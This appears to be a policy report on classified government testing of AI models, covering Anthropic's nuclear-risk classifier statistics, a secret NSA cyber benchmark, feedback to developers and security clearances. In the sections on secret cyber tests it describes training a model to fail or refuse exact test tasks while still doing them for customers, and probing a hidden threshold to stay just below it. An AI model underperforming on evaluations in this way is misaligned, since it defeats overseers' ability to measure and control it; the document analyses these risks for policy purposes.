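Anthropic reported that in its preliminary test the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations it had flagged, and later corrected the story. The two errors have very different consequences, because a missed conversation may involve a real weapons project, while a wrongly flagged one usually involves a student or a journalist.

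Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three percentages give a good estimate. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and made no other errors. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall error rate is 0.052 × *p*. That rate is also 1 − 0.962, or 0.038, so *p* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 per cent. In a set of 300, that makes roughly 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

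Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that the classifier never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged a fraction *f* of all benign prompts of this kind, its chance of making no errors on 80 of them would be (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3.7 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the test is therefore compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to 3.7 per cent. The detection rate is less uncertain because it rests on more prompts, and the same standard gives a range of about 91 to 97 per cent.

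These ranges hold only if the test prompts resemble the conversations the classifier will screen, which is doubtful. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, and someone who hides their purpose, splits a question into innocent parts or writes in another language may produce prompts that look nothing like them. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and does not say whether the published figures come from prompts held back until the end. If they don't, the figures probably make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

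### False alarms when misuse is rare

Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason, so a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that users hold a million conversations on such subjects and that one in 10,000 is a real attempt to develop a weapon. (Both numbers are invented, as the real ones are not public.) At the reported detection rate, the classifier would flag 95 of the 100 real attempts and miss five. It would also flag 3.7 per cent of the 999,900 innocent conversations, or about 37,000. A reviewer would have to read about 390 flagged conversations, on average, to find one real attempt.

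A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 1,000 false flags, and roughly one flag in 12 is real. The table also shows the results if misuse were ten times as common.

| Real attempts per million nuclear conversations | False-positive rate | Real attempts flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 99.7% |
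| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 948 | 37,000 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 948 | 1,000 | 51% |

The 3.7 per cent is the top of the range, so the true rate could be much lower, but the published test cannot distinguish between the rows. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors. This part of the evidence would be fairly easy to improve, because ordinary coursework questions contain no secrets. The company could write most of them itself and ask NNSA to check only the borderline cases.

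After deployment, Anthropic reported that the classifier had wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, during a period when events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. It gave no count, so outsiders know the false-positive rate was above zero but cannot calculate it. As this episode shows, false alarms can arrive in bursts. When a crisis makes thousands of people curious about nuclear weapons, reviewers have the largest number of innocent conversations to clear, and a real attempt would be easiest to overlook.

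Anthropic dealt with these flags through a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The wider context showed that they were harmless discussions of current events. A second step like this can make a crude first filter usable. If it removed 99 per cent of the 37,000 false flags in the worst case above and kept all 95 real ones, about one in five of the remaining flags would be real. But it might also clear a real attempt that looked like curiosity about the news, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for the two steps combined.

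The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. If the only result is an automated second check, the student never notices. A human review means a stranger reads a private conversation, even if the student is never told. If the developer refuses the request or closes the account, it obstructs the energy and medical work that the indicators were designed not to flag.

Monitoring only some traffic reduces both false flags and correct ones. Anthropic did not publish the share it monitored. If it were one conversation in ten, the classifier would catch at most about 9.5 per cent of concerning conversations. Someone who needed 20 separate conversations to make progress would still have about an 86 per cent chance of being flagged at least once if the conversations were independent trials. In practice they wouldn't be, because a person whose way of asking escapes the classifier once will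 probably escape it again.

Anthropic cited an accidental test as evidence that the classifier also catches what it should. Some of the company's red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic set because the red-teamers were not writing prompts to test the classifier. However, they were still professionals imitating a weapons builder, and Anthropic did not report catching a real one.

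### Doubts about the danger

Outsiders cannot see Claude's answers to NNSA's testers, so they cannot tell whether any were dangerous. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025), an American blog, doubted that chatbots help a bomb-maker much. It reproduced posts by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who had asked several chatbots for well-known bomb designs and received garbled results. Google's Gemini came fairly close on Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but failed completely on Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb. The blog found this hard to explain, since Wikipedia has generally accurate diagrams. It also criticised a magazine article about the classifier for not explaining how Claude had been trained or which prompts were used, and noted that a bomb-maker needs fissile material as well as a design.

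Wellerstein's experiment is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because he ran it in the summer of 2025 and models have improved much since. Even then, a chatbot that drew a bad diagram might have answered a technical question well in words. The point about fissile material is stronger. No chatbot can supply it, and the people who could realistically make or obtain it mostly work for governments that already employ weapons scientists. A model might still save those scientists time. But if so few people could act on the advice, real misuse is probably very rare, which makes the false-alarm problem worse.

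A developer that works only from open information cannot settle the question either. OpenAI tested its o1 model, released in December 2024, on radiological and nuclear tasks without using any classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that the model with its safeguards could not meaningfully assist in developing radiological or nuclear weapons, but said that it could not assess certain steps in the process and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. So both the people who doubt the danger and the developer that found little of it were judging without the classified information. NNSA has that information, and it spent a year on tests and then wrote a list. This suggests some concern, but an agency might do the same purely as a precaution.

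The classifier could be useful even if the sceptics are right about the model, because a person who tries to develop a weapon with an incompetent chatbot still reveals what they are trying to do. For detecting such attempts, NNSA's knowledge of how weapons programmes work matters more than how well Claude answered.

The secrecy of the results is harder to excuse. NNSA has a good reason to withhold transcripts, but it could let cleared auditors, such as those at the Government Accountability Office, read them and publish a short finding on whether Claude gave the testers anything beyond what open sources contain. That finding might be sensitive, though it would reveal less if it covered models that Anthropic has since withdrawn. Without some such check, the public has to rely on the word of NNSA and Anthropic, which both have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

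### Use by other developers and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The engineering may well be easy, because developers already build classifiers for other subjects. But a second company would also need the list, and NNSA would have to find staff to check the company's results. Red-teaming would take longer still, since the findings on Claude do not show what another developer's model can do. The announcement did not name any company that had agreed to adopt the method.

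The nuclear laboratories have since begun using OpenAI's models, but for a different purpose. In August 2025 the Department of Energy announced that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that researchers were using the machine to study how plutonium ages. Setting up a model for cleared scientists to use in their research removes many of the practical obstacles to a classified test. But the scientists may never try to make the model misbehave, and their work may not produce anything that OpenAI's uncleared engineers can use.

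Anthropic's own arrangement ran into trouble because of a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave them six months to phase it out. In March 2026 an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). There appears to be no public statement of the outcome. Some joint testing elsewhere in government continued despite the dispute. Intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, an official told the Associated Press, whose report NDTV carried in June as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The report does not mention NNSA.

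Anthropic's February card described the NNSA partnership in the present tense. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risk. The omission is weak evidence that the tests had stopped, because Anthropic had reorganised its safety policy around chemical and biological weapons in the meantime, and the February card had only a paragraph on the nuclear work. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but if the partnership ended, it would lose the only partner able to compare the indicators with classified knowledge as its models improve.

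### Biology and chemistry

There is little public evidence that the same method has spread to other weapons. For biology, the closest example in the Opus 4.6 card is a red-teaming exercise with NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI. It tested whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas "in a national security context". Anthropic lists the exercise among its biological evaluations but doesn't describe a government list of indicators like NNSA's.

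Most of the biological evidence comes from tests that Anthropic can describe openly. In one trial for Opus 4.6, participants who had the model performed about twice as well as those who did not, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported a score of 0.59 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.22. Readers can debate what these results mean, unlike those of the nuclear tests. This is probably because much of the relevant biology is known in universities and companies, so outside specialists such as SecureBio, which supplied several of the tests, can write hard questions without government secrets. Classified testing would add most where a government knows something that outside specialists don't, for example from studying another state's weapons programme.

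Chemical weapons receive less testing, and Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical-weapons red-teaming on Opus 5. It monitors for chemical risks and uses classifiers to block the most serious weapons content that has no legitimate use. These measures resemble the last stage of the nuclear work, but Anthropic does not attribute the classifiers to classified tests or agency-supplied indicators.

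## Secret cyber tests and what a developer learns from them

NNSA's secret tests of Claude produced a list of indicators that Anthropic's engineers could use. The government has also chosen secret tests for AI models' hacking ability, but it has not published a comparable way to give developers the results. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) and to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under that wording, an agency could send a developer detailed results or nothing at all.

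### What section 3 requires

The order published by the White House gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to produce the benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy. The wording doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it.

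The other was a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". It can also help choose the partners that receive the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The public release may come well after the release to partners, so a developer that received a useful finding during the 30 days could keep working on a repair while only the partners had the model.

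If developers can ask whether a model is covered, the government presumably has to answer yes or no, but Section 3 doesn't commit it to disclosing anything more. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to learn how their models score, but warns that the people who built the models may not find out if they lack clearances.

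Once a model is on sale, NSA can test it without the developer's agreement. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a company cannot refuse the label even if it withholds its model, and that the label comes from "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order attaches no duty to the label and does not authorise compulsory licensing, so the direct harm is limited. But customers might react to the label, and the administration can press developers in other ways, such as through the export controls behind its dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

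### A framework that few people have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft and asked that developers remain free to compare versions of a model during development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 4 August officials showed the final text to a group of companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The companies have been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

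Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, based on a partial leak, that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the framework restricts employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The reported terms mainly protect the model, and none specifies what the developer gets back.

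Companies outside the meetings know even less. Much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with nearly everything of interest redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release another 30 records, despite an agreement the two sides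 had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The refusal came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's defence of the secrecy in August, which was that unclassified things need not be "broadcast" to everyone. If the document was already classified, officials should not have shown it in full to uncleared company staff. Perhaps they left out the classified passages, or someone classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

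The index also lists 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners approved for early access to a covered model. The earliest predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered by late June. This is more than NSA had disclosed. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun providing models through the programme. The index suggests that early access for partners was under way, but it does not show that NSA had finished its benchmark or sent any developer a result. As of early December 2026, no public copy of the framework appears to exist.

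### What a developer can do with a result

Suppose NSA tests Developer X's new model on 100 hacking tasks and the model completes 60. (The numbers are invented because the real test is secret.) Success on such a test is a cause for concern. X cannot easily remove the ability, because the same knowledge of software helps the model write and repair code. But X can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with classifiers, or offer the riskier functions only to vetted customers. How well X can target these measures depends on what NSA tells it about the results.

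| Feedback | What X can do | What it gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Delay the release or restrict hacking-related uses in general | The rough position of the threshold, if X can ask often enough |
| One score | Judge how serious the result is and whether a large change helped | The government's estimate of the model's ability |
| A score for each skill | Concentrate safeguards on, say, breaking into industrial equipment | Which skills the government tests and where the model is strongest |
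| Failed examples, meaning records of the attacks the model carried out | Reproduce the attacks, train safeguards on them and check the repair | Those tasks, and perhaps unrepaired flaws in real software |
| The full test | Run it during training and challenge scoring errors | Every task, and a way to pass without making the model safer |

An answer of only "yes" would push X towards broad restrictions, which would also obstruct a hospital or bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software. X also would not know whether NSA had tested the model with its safeguards on. If they were off, strengthening them could not change the answer, even if it made the product safer.

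One-word answers can still reveal the threshold. Say X has its own test, scored from 0 to 100, and its scores rise and fall with NSA's. X submits a version that scores 50, then one that scores 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds, so seven answers narrow it to less than one point (100 ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.8). X could then weaken a model just enough to stay below the threshold. Reviewing only near-final models would prevent most of this probing, because a developer has few of them to submit, but X would then learn the result when changes are most expensive.

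A score from 100 tasks is only a rough estimate. If the tasks are a sample of the hacking that users might attempt, a score of 60 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 50 to 69 per cent for the true success rate. If X strengthens its safeguards and the next score is 55, the improvement may be chance. Scores for individual skills are less certain. If the test covers ten skills with ten tasks each, six successes on one skill give an interval of about 31 to 83 per cent. NSA would need 1,000 tasks to measure each skill as precisely as overall ability, and specialists would have to write them.

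Failed examples are the least detailed feedback that lets an engineer see what went wrong, but they may contain a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed. NSA exploits such flaws to gather foreign intelligence, so an example could even reveal one that the agency is using. The agency could avoid this by setting aside some tasks for sharing and building them around flaws that software companies have already fixed.

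Having the full test would also require X to protect it. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Daily Sabah article, relays a December Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. The report cited assessments that both companies' models face significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers, though Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, a test kept on a developer's ordinary servers might soon reach the foreign services the government most wants to keep it from. In any case, X could not lawfully store the test on such servers while it remained classified.

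### How much secrecy the test needs

Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A published test, especially one with results, could also save attackers some experimentation by showing them which tasks to give a model.

Developers could also train on a published test. With most benchmarks they would do this to raise their scores, but a high score here brings a government review, so a developer may want a lower one. It could train its model to fail or refuse the exact tasks in the test while still performing similar ones for customers. Developers have only a modest incentive to do this while they can openly decline the review, but they would have a stronger one if Congress made the review compulsory.

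However, a developer cannot correct errors in a test it cannot see. Suppose the designers of one task accidentally leave the answer in a file that the model can open. A model that reads the file will appear skilled at hacking. Someone at the developer who saw the record of that attempt would probably notice the mistake within minutes, but a developer that received only a score would have no grounds to object. NSA's own staff might miss the mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

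There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they apply only weakly to many of the facts around them. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many tasks there are, how uncertain the score is, or whether the safeguards were on, while X needs all of this to interpret its result. The case for keeping the threshold secret is stronger. Publishing it would help a developer stop just short of it, but would also let companies that missed the August meetings work out whether the framework applies to them. Since the review is voluntary, helping those companies seems more important.

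### Ways to share more

NSA could send each developer an unclassified summary with a classified annex. For X, the summary might read: "The model is covered. With safeguards off, it completed between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks. It was strongest at turning known flaws into working attacks." The annex would contain the records of the attacks, for cleared staff to read in an approved room. This summary would let X tighten the right safeguards, and it would disclose the model's skill only in broad terms. The annex would be less useful than it seems, because a cleared engineer still could not write its details into a filter on X's commercial servers. NSA should therefore put as much as it can into the summary.

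A public benchmark that tests the same skills as the secret one would help earlier in development. Its tasks would be harmless, such as attacks on practice systems or on old software with known flaws. NSA could run both tests on models already on sale and publish the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that the public scores accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the secret ones. A developer could then use the public test throughout training to estimate its score on the secret test. If developers trained on the public tasks, the two scores would agree less closely, but NSA would notice and could write new public tasks.

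Tests can also be private without being classified. In July, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in select areas on data exclusive to the platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data from developers helps prevent them from training on the test. If the tasks are not hazardous in themselves, they don't need to be classified, and testers can use an ordinary confidentiality agreement to show an uncleared engineer the tasks her model failed. The testers would then replace those tasks. This approach would suit much of cyber testing, but not tasks that reveal the NSA's own methods.

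Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure premises and work with the agencies concerned, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would keep the final decision. An assessor could find the misplaced answer file without exposing the test to X. But the centres depend on government contracts, which may make them reluctant to contradict NSA. Their checks would also take up part of the 30 days, and X's engineers would still need a summary or examples to work from.

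### CAISSI's less secret tests

CAISI, the NIST testing centre, already offers developers a less secret route. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models for national security testing before public release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary arrangements under Biden. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under the new agreements, though a review could affect how and when a model reaches the public.

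The centre leads on unclassified evaluations, while section 3 puts NSA's director in charge of the determination based on the classified cyber benchmark. There appears to be no public list of which CAISSI tests, if any, run in classified settings. The centre's staff may well take part in other agencies' secret tests, since its role includes coordinating with those agencies. The public descriptions of the May agreements also do not specify whether a company receives scores, examples or only a general assessment.

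Unclassified tests can give developers detailed findings. In an earlier case, in 2025, the centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could access. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre's report. Its engineers could work that quickly because they knew exactly what to repair, which a yes-or-no answer or a score could not have told them. Section 3 is unlikely to produce fixes as quickly, because reducing a model's general skill at hacking is harder than fixing a flaw in a product's security.

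The centre also used to publish evaluations, including reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. A published evaluation lets other researchers examine the method and lets a company compare its model with a rival's. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he supported NSA's role in testing but asked that the centre's research still be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help future researchers and the companies that develop models and benchmarks.

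Congress pursued the question in August, including in a senators' letter dated the 3rd, but no answer appears to be public. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let officials soften findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

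Developers may still receive results in private now that the centre has stopped publishing them. But a company without an agreement learns nothing from the centre's tests of other models, and outsiders can no longer compare what different developers' models can do. The agencies can still issue public guidance. In October, CAISSI, NSA and CISA issued incident guidance that advises developers to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigured systems frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But an engineer can't learn from such general advice how her own model performed.

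The division of work between the two routes has been in dispute since before the order. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. In August, after the framework was finished, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in evaluations. A developer could therefore give the same model to both CAISI and NSA, receive examples from one and a single word from the other, and be unable to tell whether the two had found the same problem.

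## Clearing selected engineers

Clearing a few engineers would let a developer use classified annexes and threat reports that nobody has found a way to rewrite in unclassified form. The process takes most of a year and starts with clearing the company, because an engineer's clearance is of little use to her employer until the employer has one too.

### Clearing the company

The rules for companies are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117). The Department of War applies them to most contractors through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also investigates individual applicants.

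The process starts when a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows sponsorship at any stage of a contract or agreement at which the company must have access. A security partnership under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might count as an agreement, which could help a developer that sells nothing to the government. The access would still have to serve a legitimate government requirement.

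The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer (who oversees the protection of classified information) and the official in charge of detecting insider threats all need clearances. The government may require clearances for other directors and executives, or let the company formally exclude them from access to classified information. A developer whose chief executive is not eligible could try to get a clearance for a subsidiary with a different senior manager. Officials assess parent and subsidiary separately, but can require the parent to hold a clearance too.

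Officials also review the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. They check whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Foreign loans and income can count, as can foreign-owned shares. If the concern is ownership, the remedy depends on how much control the foreign investor has.

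| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | Limit on the company's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few votes to put anyone on the board | A board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified information | No special limit |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared American outside director | No special limit |
| Effective control | A special security agreement, which leaves the owner a minority voice on the board | Top Secret, Restricted Data and some other categories generally need a separate national-interest decision |
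| Effective control | A voting trust or proxy agreement, which gives the owner's votes to cleared Americans | No special limit |

Foreign investment does not necessarily disqualify a developer, but each new funding round can reopen the review of its foreign ownership. The company has to report share transfers that affect control, and any negotiations that could reasonably give a foreign interest effective control. If the company refuses a remedy, the government can invalidate its clearance.

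A sponsoring agency can also request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined agreement. It has to explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. This seems to suit a developer that needs only one agency's threat reports. The company doesn't need approved storage if its staff read everything on government premises.

### Clearing the engineer

The company must decide that an engineer's access is essential to its classified work before it requests a clearance for her. It must keep such requests to the minimum and may not use them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". If she needs access while the agreement is being negotiated, she can apply while the company's application is pending, but she can't see anything classified until both applications are approved.

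The engineer proves her citizenship and completes a long questionnaire, the SF 86, about her past addresses, jobs, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. (A non-citizen cannot get a full clearance, but a Limited Access Authorization may allow access to specified material.) The facility security officer checks that the form is complete and may not share the answers with anyone else in the company, including her manager. Investigators then search records and, if necessary, interview her and people who know her.

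Adjudicators decide clearance cases under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), whose 13 guidelines include foreign influence, drug involvement, finances, outside activities and misuse of information technology. An engineer who has parents in China, used cannabis in the past or broke into someone's server as a teenager is not automatically barred. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the problem is and whether the engineer was honest about it, and they resolve remaining doubts in favour of national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage people in places such as Silicon Valley.

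If the engineer is approved, she signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. She then enters continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. These checks have largely replaced reinvestigations at fixed intervals. Her employer must also report adverse information about her and any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service is interested in her. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports about 984,000 industry enrolments in continuous vetting. Companies complain that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new classified programme.

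The Department of Energy decides who may see nuclear-weapons information, and it has its own clearances. Its L clearance covers ordinary classified information up to Secret, but Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data require a Q clearance. An engineer would probably need a Q to read NNSA's detailed findings about a model, even if they were marked only Secret. A Q requires the same depth of investigation as a Top Secret clearance.

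### How long it takes

In the latest figures DCSA has given to industry, a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average and a first Secret clearance takes 197. For Top Secret, the initial paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. For Secret, the same stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Adjudication is the longest stage at both levels, so hiring more investigators would only shorten a stage that accounts for less than half of the wait. These figures do not include the time needed to clear the company itself.

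Government-wide reports give lower numbers. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts investigations at 60 days for the Top Secret tier and 40 for the Secret tier, but it omits adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA's industry figures used to omit the slowest tenth too, so the 227 days for Top Secret that ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reported in March cannot be compared directly with today's 243. Some government-wide averages cover the whole process, but they include many military recruits. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) notes that this makes the results very different from those for contractor cases.

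The council also reports, based on incomplete data from agencies, that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision. This does little to help an AI engineer, who already has a job and is waiting only for access.

Even the 243-day figure may be imprecise. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a recruitment company's blog, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 per cent. Waits could also grow, since DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, partly because of alerts from continuous vetting.

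### Shorter routes

The Department of Homeland Security has a programme for clearing private-sector experts who have no government contract. Under the procedure in CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), a federal official nominates someone who sits on an industry coordinating council or association, or whose job involves protecting infrastructure, and a senior official in the nominator's department approves the nomination. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* section also opens the application process to "any other person" whom the Secretary of Homeland Security considers appropriate, so a developer need not operate critical infrastructure to apply.

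This route saves the company more time than it saves the engineer. Homeland Security does much of the work of a company's security officer under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* section, which covers a related programme for sharing classified cyber information. But the engineer still completes the questionnaire and waits for a decision. According to DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, nominators seek a Secret clearance, which would not let her read a Top Secret intercept. The programme is also small. In 2022 CISA expected about 550 nominees a year, including state, local and tribal officials.

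Temporary eligibility lets a citizen start classified work before the full investigation is finished, if nothing adverse has appeared. It normally lasts up to a year, and the holder cannot appeal if the government withdraws it. A temporary Secret clearance is enough for many threat reports but does not cover Restricted Data. Even temporary Top Secret eligibility covers Restricted Data only up to the Secret level, and only for someone who already holds a final Secret clearance.

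A single briefing needs only a temporary clearance. In 2013 the FBI granted these to scores of bank executives to brief them on the attacks then disrupting their websites. An agency could do the same for a developer's security chief, who would leave with a better idea of the threat but no documents. This works well for a decision such as whether to restrict access to model weights, but badly for an engineering problem that will take months, because the security chief could not go back to check a detail.

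The emergency exception in section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 does not require the recipient to have a clearance or citizenship, so it is the only route here that could allow disclosure of classified information to a foreign national within hours. The agency should keep custody of any documents in all but the most extraordinary circumstances. It must also obtain a nondisclosure agreement, after the disclosure if necessary, and notify the agency that produced the information, normally within 72 hours. The order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, so officials cannot use the exception to release Restricted Data.

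Another possibility is for the engineer to join the government for a while. LawAI examined three kinds of appointment:

- Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with the person's employer, but they exclude for-profit companies, where most frontier engineers work.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, who may not do work that regular employees already do.
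- Schedule A appointments, a flexible form of federal hiring, allow a wider range of work but offer no cost-sharing.

Hiring through these routes routinely takes three to six months, and the appointee may still need a clearance. An appointment also does little to help the engineer's employer. Federal conflict-of-interest rules generally bar officials from work that affects companies whose stock they own, and frontier engineers often own stock in their employers. When she returns to the company, she must still keep what she learned secret and has no right to use it.

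The same difficulty affects the reserve of outside experts in section 5(b) of NSPM-11. The White House describes the reserve as support for federal efforts. A reservist might help NSA respond to the theft of a model, but the memorandum gives her no authority to take classified findings back to her company. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will be created. The director of the federal personnel office had 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish it, but was not required to enroll anyone in that time.

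### Cleared staff at developers today

Some developers already employ cleared people because the government is a customer. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises cleared engineers to help the government use its models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI also runs and updates the classifiers on that deployment. The safety and alignment researchers are the closest public example of cleared staff who work on safeguards, but their task is to keep the department's use within agreed limits. The published terms do not give them access to intelligence about OpenAI's attackers, or to weapons findings that would help protect ChatGPT.

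Anthropic also has cleared staff. In a court filing quoted by longform.social, it said the government had consistently provided the clearances its personnel needed for classified work. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were inside NSA, helping the agency use and customise Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Their work is customer support, but engineers who see where NSA finds the model most useful may also learn which abilities most need safeguards. Whether they may apply that knowledge to the commercial product depends on what NSA releases.

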